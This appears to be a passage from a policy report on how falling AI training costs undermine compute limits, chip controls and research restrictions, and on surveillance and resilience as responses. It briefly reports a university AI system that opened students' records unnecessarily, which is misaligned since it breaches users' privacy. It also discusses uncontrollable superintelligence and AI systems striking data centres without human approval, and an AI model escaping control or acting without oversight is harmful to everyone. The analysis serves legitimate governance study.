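Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, saves more computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that it can reduce the amount needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold, if the new model has to be good at many things. The savings can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

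The cheapest method combines distillation with weights that somebody else has published. In one case, developers took Qwen2.5, an openly downloadable model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The result scored 62% on a difficult science exam, against 72% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. About 4 billion fragments of text are enough for this kind of training. By the rule of thumb for training compute, one pass through them takes

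6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP,

which a single H100 could do in about three weeks. That is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in MIRI's proposal. The figure leaves out the far larger run that produced Qwen2.5, but Alibaba had already paid for that.

Distillation has limits. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34% on the same exam. Companies can keep their best models private, and a developer who wants strong reasoning across many tasks still has to train the model by trial and error. So distillation mostly helps developers follow the leaders, and if a training limit halted the leaders, copiers would soon run out of better models to copy.

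### How far behind the open models are

Anyone who can download a capable model does not need to train one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that a closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

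Other tests show a longer delay, though still under a year. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. In hacking, Barry found a delay of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and a British government institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

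Open models also reach these scores with less computation. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after training with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, but its training used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Anthropic has also accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models, so distillation may explain part of the difference.

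### What a training threshold misses

GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model when it came out, yet by that estimate it would have fallen below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI had used more computation to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 and put more effort into post-training. Grok 4, from xAI, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP but scored slightly lower than GPT-5, so a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have focused on the less capable model.

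A law can count the computation used in post-training, as California's does, but the computation used to run a finished model is harder to count. Many models now give better answers if they work on a question for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The price of getting a given score from an AI model has been falling 13-fold a year, according to Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*. That price doesn't belong in an estimate of training costs because it covers only the use of a model. But its fall means that the owner of a model trained just below the limit can get more out of it every year without breaking the rule.

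### What a billion-dollar run costs later

If efficiency triples each year and chips give a third more computation per dollar, the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.33 ≈ 4 a year. After five years, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost

$1 billion ÷ 4^5 ≈ $980,000.

The table compares this rate with others. The slow case uses the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs, and the moderate case uses the rate at 10^23 FLOP. The fast case combines Epoch AI's best guess about efficiency with its recent figure for chips.

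| Case | Efficiency, per year | Chips, per year | Cost after 3 years | Cost after 5 years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.5× | 1.3× | $135 million | $35 million | 10 |
| Moderate | 2.23× | 1.3× | $41 million | $5 million | 6.5 |
| Main | 3× | 1.33× | $16 million | $1 million | 5 |
| Fast | 10× | 1.49× | $300,000 | $1,400 | 2.6 |

The $1,400 figure is not credible because it extends a rate measured over a few years for too long, and the main case could be wrong for the same reason. All four cases assume that good methods spread to everyone and that chips are for sale at the market price. They also count only the final run. Failed experiments can cost more than that run, as they do at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, according to Epoch AI. A novice would therefore not get the same result from $1 million as an experienced team.

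A training limit might slow the decline in training costs. Leading companies discover many of the new methods while building larger models, and MIRI's proposal would also restrict research on algorithms directly. Even in the slow case, a mid-sized company could afford in five years a training run that costs a billion dollars today.

Better algorithms also undermine any threshold that stays fixed. At threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, which is below even MIRI's proposed ceiling. About 130 H100s could do that in 90 days. A government that wanted to keep the capability out of reach would have to lower the threshold every year. Developers can also spread training over many small sites, at about three times the cost by the estimate of Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

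### The arithmetic of many violators

Suppose enforcers stop each violator with probability *d*, and each case is independent of the others. With *n* violators, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − *d*^*n*.

To have a 90% chance of stopping all of them, enforcers need *d* to be at least 0.9^(1/*n*).

| Violators | Chance that at least one escapes, if *d* is 95% | Average number who escape | *d* needed for a 90% chance of stopping all |
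|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.15 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 98.95% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 | 99.89% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50 | 99.99% |

The last figure allows about one failure in 9,500 cases, so each of the four steps from detection to response would have to succeed about 99.997% of the time. The record of nuclear intelligence, inspections and export controls shows nothing close to that reliability.

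Whether this matters depends on what the limit is for. If the danger from AI grew with the number of forbidden models, stopping 95 violators out of 100 would be a great success. The table is alarming only if one successful violator is enough to do the damage, as people who fear that a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone believe. One could also be enough if they published the weights, since everyone else would then have the model.

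Real cases would not be independent. If enforcement stopped 99.99% of violators half the time and 90% the other half, the average would still be about 95%. But with 100 violators, the chance that at least one escapes would be about 50%, rather than the 99.4% for independent cases, because nearly all the escapes would happen in the weaker periods, when about ten would escape. The average number of escapes would still be five. Violators can also learn from each other, since a method of hiding chips that works once will probably work for the next buyer. A smuggler who confesses may also expose a dozen customers.

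### How many would try

The table includes only parties that attempt a forbidden run, and most of those that can afford one never will. If enforcers have a 95% chance of catching each violator, they have at least a 90% chance of stopping everyone as long as no more than two try. If a thousand parties could afford the run, at least 998 would have to choose not to try for enforcers to have that chance.

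Enforcement may still be feasible as the number of possible violators grows. Most companies obey laws they could break, particularly when their directors might go to prison, and a 95% chance of failure would deter almost anyone whose own government enforced the limit. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons never tried.

Cheaper training weakens deterrence in two ways. A violator who is caught loses the money already spent, and $1 million is much less to lose than $1 billion. A cheap attempt is also easy to repeat. Someone who has a 5% chance of success each time, and whom no punishment stops from trying again, has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. Fines would do little to deter such a person, so enforcement would depend more on prison sentences or on taking away the chips, neither of which works when a government protects the violator.

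### A race between hiding and finding

Nuclear inspectors may face a similar problem. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a mathematical model of a race between technologies that help states hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. They define a proliferator's relative advantage at time *t* as

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*),

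where *P* is the ability to evade detection and *D* the ability to detect. *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50, so the inspectors are ahead. AI and tools such as 3D printing make *P* grow smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, set by physical limits such as the need for nuclear material. *D* rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991. As the advantage shifts towards the proliferator, the chance of detection falls, though never below 10%.

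The model uses an assumed average rate of one secret attempt every 20 years. In a second version, the rate can rise up to fourfold once states see that detection has fallen far behind. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

| How fast the ability to hide doubles | Attempts at a constant rate | Attempts rise when detection lags | Attempts rise, but governments invest heavily in detection |
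|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 16% | 16% | Close to 0% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The heavy investment consists of three large improvements in detection in the first six years, instead of two small ones. It works very well against slow progress in concealment but poorly against fast progress. When concealment improves quickly, making a detection improvement two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large. In the fastest case, extra attempts add more to the danger than the loss of detection does by itself.

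These percentages are illustrative. Allison and Herzog chose most of the inputs because they seemed plausible, and they acknowledge that real attempts are not independent, since one country's bomb gives its rivals a reason to want their own. Their model also has a limit that AI training may lack. A bomb will always require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however good the software, but nobody knows how little computation a dangerous AI model requires. The difference in pace carries over best to AI, since algorithms improve every month for commercial reasons, while a new inspection right can take years to negotiate.

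### When enforcement becomes the binding constraint

Once somebody who wants to train a model with a forbidden capability can afford the chips, power and staff, only enforcement can stop them. Until then, repealing the limit would change nothing, because the price is too high for anyone who wants to train such a model.

Each party reaches this point at a different time. If a run costs *C* today and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, a party with a budget of *B* can afford it after

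*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln *r* years.

If a training run costs $1 billion and that cost falls fourfold each year, a company with $50 million to spend could afford it in 2.2 years and a group with $1 million in five. In the slow case, they would need 4.5 and 10.3 years. The richest AI companies and governments can already afford such a run, so a limit on today's largest runs would depend on enforcement from its first day. At first, enforcers would know every actor able to break the limit. The problem would come later, when more actors are willing and able to break it than enforcers can reliably stop. In the earlier example, enforcers could reliably stop only two.

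Export controls can postpone that moment by making chips more expensive for violators, but not by much. A black-market price ten times the normal one would delay each party by 1.7 years in the main case and 3.4 years in the slow one. Controls that left too few chips for sale at any price would delay them much longer.

### Whether old capabilities still matter

The growing number of possible violators may matter less than it seems, because capabilities are always old by the time they become cheap. When a small group can train a model as good as today's best, large companies and governments will have much better ones, which they can use to find security flaws, detect fraud or design vaccines. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

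The argument is strongest where attackers and defenders compete directly, as in computer security. Even there, a better model isn't always enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model about half a year behind the frontier in hacking, could turn newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the study). The defenders had already found and fixed the flaws, but they lost that advantage in the time it took to deliver the update.

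Some dangers also depend on what a model can do, regardless of how good other models are. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be just as useful to that novice after better models appeared. Defenders might by then be able to develop vaccines faster, but they would still have to manufacture and distribute them, which takes far longer than running a model. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods, defenders could not safely build a better one to protect themselves.

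A limit on training also undermines this argument, because defenders stay ahead only while they keep improving their models. If law-abiding developers have to stop at the limit while the cost of reaching it keeps falling, their lead shrinks every year, and anyone who secretly trains above the limit overtakes them.

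## What states could do once many can afford to train

As training gets cheaper, a government can tighten its limit, slow the fall in cost, use the remaining time to make AI safer, or prepare for the limit to fail. Some of these choices would affect people who have never trained a model.

### Registering smaller collections of chips

The simplest response is to lower the threshold every year and require owners of ever smaller groups of chips to register them. Scher and colleagues would start with groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would have 120 days to list these groups and move them into monitored buildings, and would then have to report each planned transfer 14 days ahead. Private owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

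A threshold of 16 is already close to the lowest that inspectors could enforce. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. Yet they also calculate that, unless research stops, the size of cluster that needs monitoring will fall threefold every year. Starting from 16 chips, it would reach a single chip after

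ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

About a year and a half later, the limit would fall to the level of a good gaming card, which has roughly a fifth of an H100's speed. The starting limit of 16 also leaves little margin. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe, but that it will probably stay safe for some time.

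Keeping a register of AI chips need not cost much. Governments already register more than a billion motor vehicles. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares chip controls to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, accept inspections and record their sales, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. Alexander guesses that similar rules would add a few percent to the price of AI chips. Monitoring what the chips do would need extra equipment, which Rodriguez and Cox estimate would cost several billion dollars at first and then 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

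Those estimates are for an industry of large companies. Inspectors could use a registry to find out who owns a chip, but not what the owner computes with it. If one chip were enough for a forbidden run, inspectors would have to monitor computers in homes and offices. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and consider it morally undesirable even if it worked.

### Capping or shrinking the stock of chips

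Governments could instead limit chip production. TSMC makes most AI chips on a process that probably only two or three of its plants support, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that the chips need. Scher and colleagues propose letting a council led by the United States and China limit yearly production to replacements for worn-out chips and a modest expansion. If inspectors could not stop smuggling, the fallback would be to ban new AI chips.

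The council would need a way to secure Taiwan's cooperation without settling whether Taiwan is a country. Nuclear inspections offer a model, because Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States.

A cap might eventually have to cover ordinary electronics. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. But if production of consumer chips were on course to double, the project proposes that governments sell a limited number of production permits or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

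Capping production makes chips scarce, but it does not stop each chip from becoming more useful. If training efficiency triples every year, the world's stock of chips would have to shrink by two-thirds a year just to keep its total training power constant. From about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that would leave

22 million ÷ 3^5 ≈ 90,000

after five years. If 1.5% of the original chips had escaped the register and still worked, their owners would have 330,000, more than three times as many as everyone else combined. Deep cuts would therefore make the hidden chips far more important than they are today.

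They would also be expensive. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could take private chips by compulsory purchase, which requires fair compensation. At their 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying all 22 million would cost nearly $700 billion, not counting the chip industry's lost sales. Freezing production would cost less than destroying working chips. Larsen thinks limiting compute might be easier to enforce than the AI Futures Project's own plan, which relies on limiting algorithms.

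### Restricting research

MIRI's proposal also aims to keep training from getting cheaper by restricting research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on spreading training over many sites, and on designing and manufacturing AI chips. An international office would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Anyone training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

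Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the restricted work, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this could work because the most important group is small. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

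Knowledge is much harder to inspect than hardware. An inspector can count the chips in a room, but an idea has no serial number, a researcher can take it abroad in her head, and nobody can recall it after publication. Experiments can also be very small. The largest runs in the study by Gundlach and colleagues took about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could complete in

10^18 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2,500 seconds, or 42 minutes.

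A small group might overlook a method that helps only in larger training runs, but enforcers could not rely on that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and warn that the next such advance could come with little notice. Other approaches to AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

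AI systems make a research ban harder to police. Interviews and employment records can reveal what people are working on, but not what a company is using its models for. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research substantially. That is no longer true, so inspectors would also have to check how companies use their existing models. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one.

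States have tried to restrict knowledge, with mixed results. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. Until 1996 American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, but free encryption software still spread around the world.

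Paying researchers may work better than threatening them. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each to do something else would cost $5 billion a year, less than 2% of what Nvidia now earns annually from data centres. But the payments would miss unknown researchers, such as a graduate student who has the next good idea.

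The AI Futures Project rejects secrecy and proposes that companies be allowed to study new algorithms but required to publish them, with governments deciding which ones are too dangerous to use. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that publication would let anyone check the regulators' reasons. Publication would also make the banned methods available to any secret project.

### Using the time a limit buys

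The AI Futures Project does not expect any limit to last. *Introducing Plan A* explains that once someone can train a dangerous AI on "academic-grade hardware", the United States and China will no longer be able to verify an agreement, because either could hide a few scattered supercomputers. The project plans to finish the most important safety work before then.

The AI Futures Project calls its scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, once the two governments have paused training and can monitor almost all chips, they raise the permitted level of capability together, mainly by adding chips. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. These systems work inside heavily guarded data centres on making more powerful AI safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

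Alexander has two other worries about a long delay, neither related to cheap training. Agreements tend to decay, as the Iran deal did, and the world would go without AI's help against dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The schedule depends on slowing algorithmic progress. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP in 2030, and governments can no longer control it once it takes 10^24. To delay that until 2040, they would have to keep the yearly improvement in efficiency below

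100^(1/10) ≈ 1.6-fold,

compared with about threefold in recent years. At threefold, the time would run out in just over four years.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, sees a danger in the chips that would accumulate under the plan. He calculates that the world's computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, developers could use all those chips to build better AI. Davidson uses the project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would otherwise last a year. Its last column replaces the fivefold speedup with Larsen's range of 3.5 to 8 times.

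| When the agreement collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length, if tenfold compute means fivefold speed | Length, using Larsen's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 6 to 30 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 2 hours to 2.4 days |

The figures for 2040 are hard to believe, because some experiments and training runs take time however many chips a developer has. But even an explosion lasting a month would leave governments very little time to react. Anyone who broke the agreement could also immediately start using the published but forbidden algorithms. Each side would know this and might cheat first because it feared the other was about to.

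The scenario relies on "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Each country puts its data centres where the other could destroy them, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them coded permission. Davidson doubts that either side could detect cheating and destroy the chips within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. If the United States cheated, China could join the race and keep its data centres, or attack and lose them too. Attacking would also leave China further behind. In the scenario's 2040, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but after mutual destruction it would have only about a tenth, because the United States has far more chips in protected storage. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval. This would prevent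 hesitation, but it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

Davidson would rather stop building chips first and let capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas persuading them to destroy a huge stock would be very hard. But better algorithms also bring training within reach of small groups. Davidson would favour algorithms that work well only on large or specialised computers, though nobody knows whether researchers could find enough of them. A government that mainly fears a sudden race between superpowers has good reason to prefer Davidson's version, while one that mainly fears many small violators should prefer the original.

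### Watching everyone

If small groups could train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, the remaining way to prevent it would be to watch people instead of chips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for considering this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technology in general. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn without seeing them first. Most have been good or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.
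2. Having drawn no black ball so far does not show that the urn contains none, and nobody can put a ball back.
3. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but that was luck. Physics might have allowed anyone to make a bomb in a kitchen.
4. Among billions of people, a few would use such a bomb whatever the punishment.
5. States today can't watch everyone closely enough to stop those few in time, and can't reliably act together against a threat that crosses borders.
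6. A civilisation that draws such a ball will therefore probably be devastated unless it gains much stronger powers of prevention.

Bostrom considered stopping dangerous research and changing people's motives, but thought neither was likely to be enough. As an example of policing that might be enough, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings and alert an official to anything suspicious. He estimated that if the system cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

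Bostrom's argument is conditional. He did not say that the urn contains a black ball or that governments should hand out the collars now, and he warned that building such a system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". The argument applies to AI only if a small group could train a model that does catastrophic damage and nobody else could contain it. People who expect a single uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone already accept that nobody could contain it. Whether a small group could train such a model depends on how far training costs can fall.

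Even excellent software would raise millions of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are trying to train a catastrophic model, and over a year the software flags 99% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 guilty people and 8 million innocent ones, so a flagged person would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being guilty. At ten hours per case, 44,000 full-time investigators could check them all. Governments could afford that, but they would investigate millions of innocent people every year and still miss ten guilty ones.

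Watching fewer people works much better. If all the violators were among 20 million people with the necessary skills, the same test would flag only 20,000 innocent people, and about 1 in 21 of those flagged would be guilty. This is a reason to keep controls on chips and specialists for as long as those controls work.

Someone also has to act on the alarms. Alexander recounts that OpenAI banned a user's account over troubling posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided the threat was not credible or imminent enough to report. Months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Canada.

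The more serious objection is that governments could abuse the system. A government with a complete record of everyone's conversations could find its critics as easily as it found illegal AI developers. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government would be especially durable, because its people would have no freer country to flee to or compare it with. Bostrom proposed requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could see a recording, but that would help only while the bodies stayed independent. The system also would not stop a government from secretly training a forbidden model itself, since that government would control the cameras.

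Critics raise the same fear about much milder controls. Séb Krier, a policy researcher who once worked for the British government, objected that the AI Futures Project's monitoring was "designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". The project replied that the American president can already look inside data centres and block a company's products, and that its plan would let the public and foreign governments see what the American government sees. The reply is right about the law, but it doesn't resolve Krier's worry, because a power that takes months of legal argument to use is much weaker than one that an official can exercise with a switch.

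### Preparing for what gets through

Once a capability is cheap to develop, a government could also stop trying to prevent it and instead reduce the harm it does. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2025) recommend reducing harm alongside controls, because restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They divide the work into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage afterwards. Krier generally prefers trial and error, but thinks a few dangers, such as biological weapons, justify precautions in advance.

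| Harm | What defenders can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Find flaws first and install fixes faster | Old machines that nobody updates |
| Fraud and impersonation | Check identities and delay large payments | Victims of new tricks |
| Engineered diseases | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, store masks, clean indoor air, speed up vaccines | Deaths before the defences take effect |
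| An AI outside human control | Secure computers and limit what any one system can reach | Most of the danger, if the AI is far more capable than its opponents |
| Oppression by a government using AI | Strengthen courts, elections and a free press | Most of the danger, if the government controls them |

Disease shows why speed matters. If cases kept doubling every five days, 100 cases would become about 100 million in 100 days. A vaccine that reached people in 100 days would be an extraordinary achievement, but too late for many of them. Masks and clean air can work from the first day if governments have paid for them beforehand.

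Scher and colleagues think resilience is worthwhile but insufficient, because some technologies may permanently favour attackers, and even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time. They add that superintelligence could create weapons nobody has thought of. This is a strong objection to relying on resilience against superintelligence, but a much weaker one to relying on it against last year's chatbots, whose abilities defenders have had time to study.

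Defenders also need to hear about failures early. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university's AI system that had opened students' personal records unnecessarily. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record, because no rule required one. August wants developers to register frontier models before release, report incidents by a legal deadline and admit independent auditors to their test systems. Governments would then learn what the next cheap models can probably do, although these measures would not slow anyone down or expose a secret developer.

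The cost of resilience could range from modest to immense. Checking DNA orders is cheap compared with rebuilding old computer systems. Larsen lists a $100 trillion defence plan for the mid-2030s among the AI Futures Project's unfinished work. That sum is close to the world's current annual output, although the scenario assumes a vastly richer economy by then.

### Old powers and new ones

| Response | Powers that states already use | What would be new |
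|---|---|---|
| Registering smaller groups of chips | Registers of vehicles and medicines, export licences | Inspecting what people compute on their own machines |
| Capping chip production | Export controls, the phase-out of ozone-destroying gases | Rival powers jointly shrinking one of the world's largest industries |
| Restricting research | Nuclear secrecy, secrecy orders on patents | A worldwide ban on work that thousands of people now do openly |
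| A time-limited bargain | Arms control treaties and inspections | Giving a rival the means to shut down most of a country's computing |
| Mass surveillance | Wiretaps, bank reporting, ordinary policing | Continuous monitoring of everyone, in every country |
| Resilience | Public health, computer security, disaster planning | Mainly greater speed and scale |

Resilience is the only one of these options that a government can pursue alone, with powers it already has and without reducing anyone's freedom very much. Chip registration with a threshold of 10,000 chips is an ordinary power, similar to licensing a power station, but it becomes a new one as the threshold falls, and at a single chip it would require much of the surveillance that Bostrom described. Production caps and research restrictions could postpone the need for that new power, but only if the United States and China both enforced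 them, and research restrictions would themselves control what people may study and publish.
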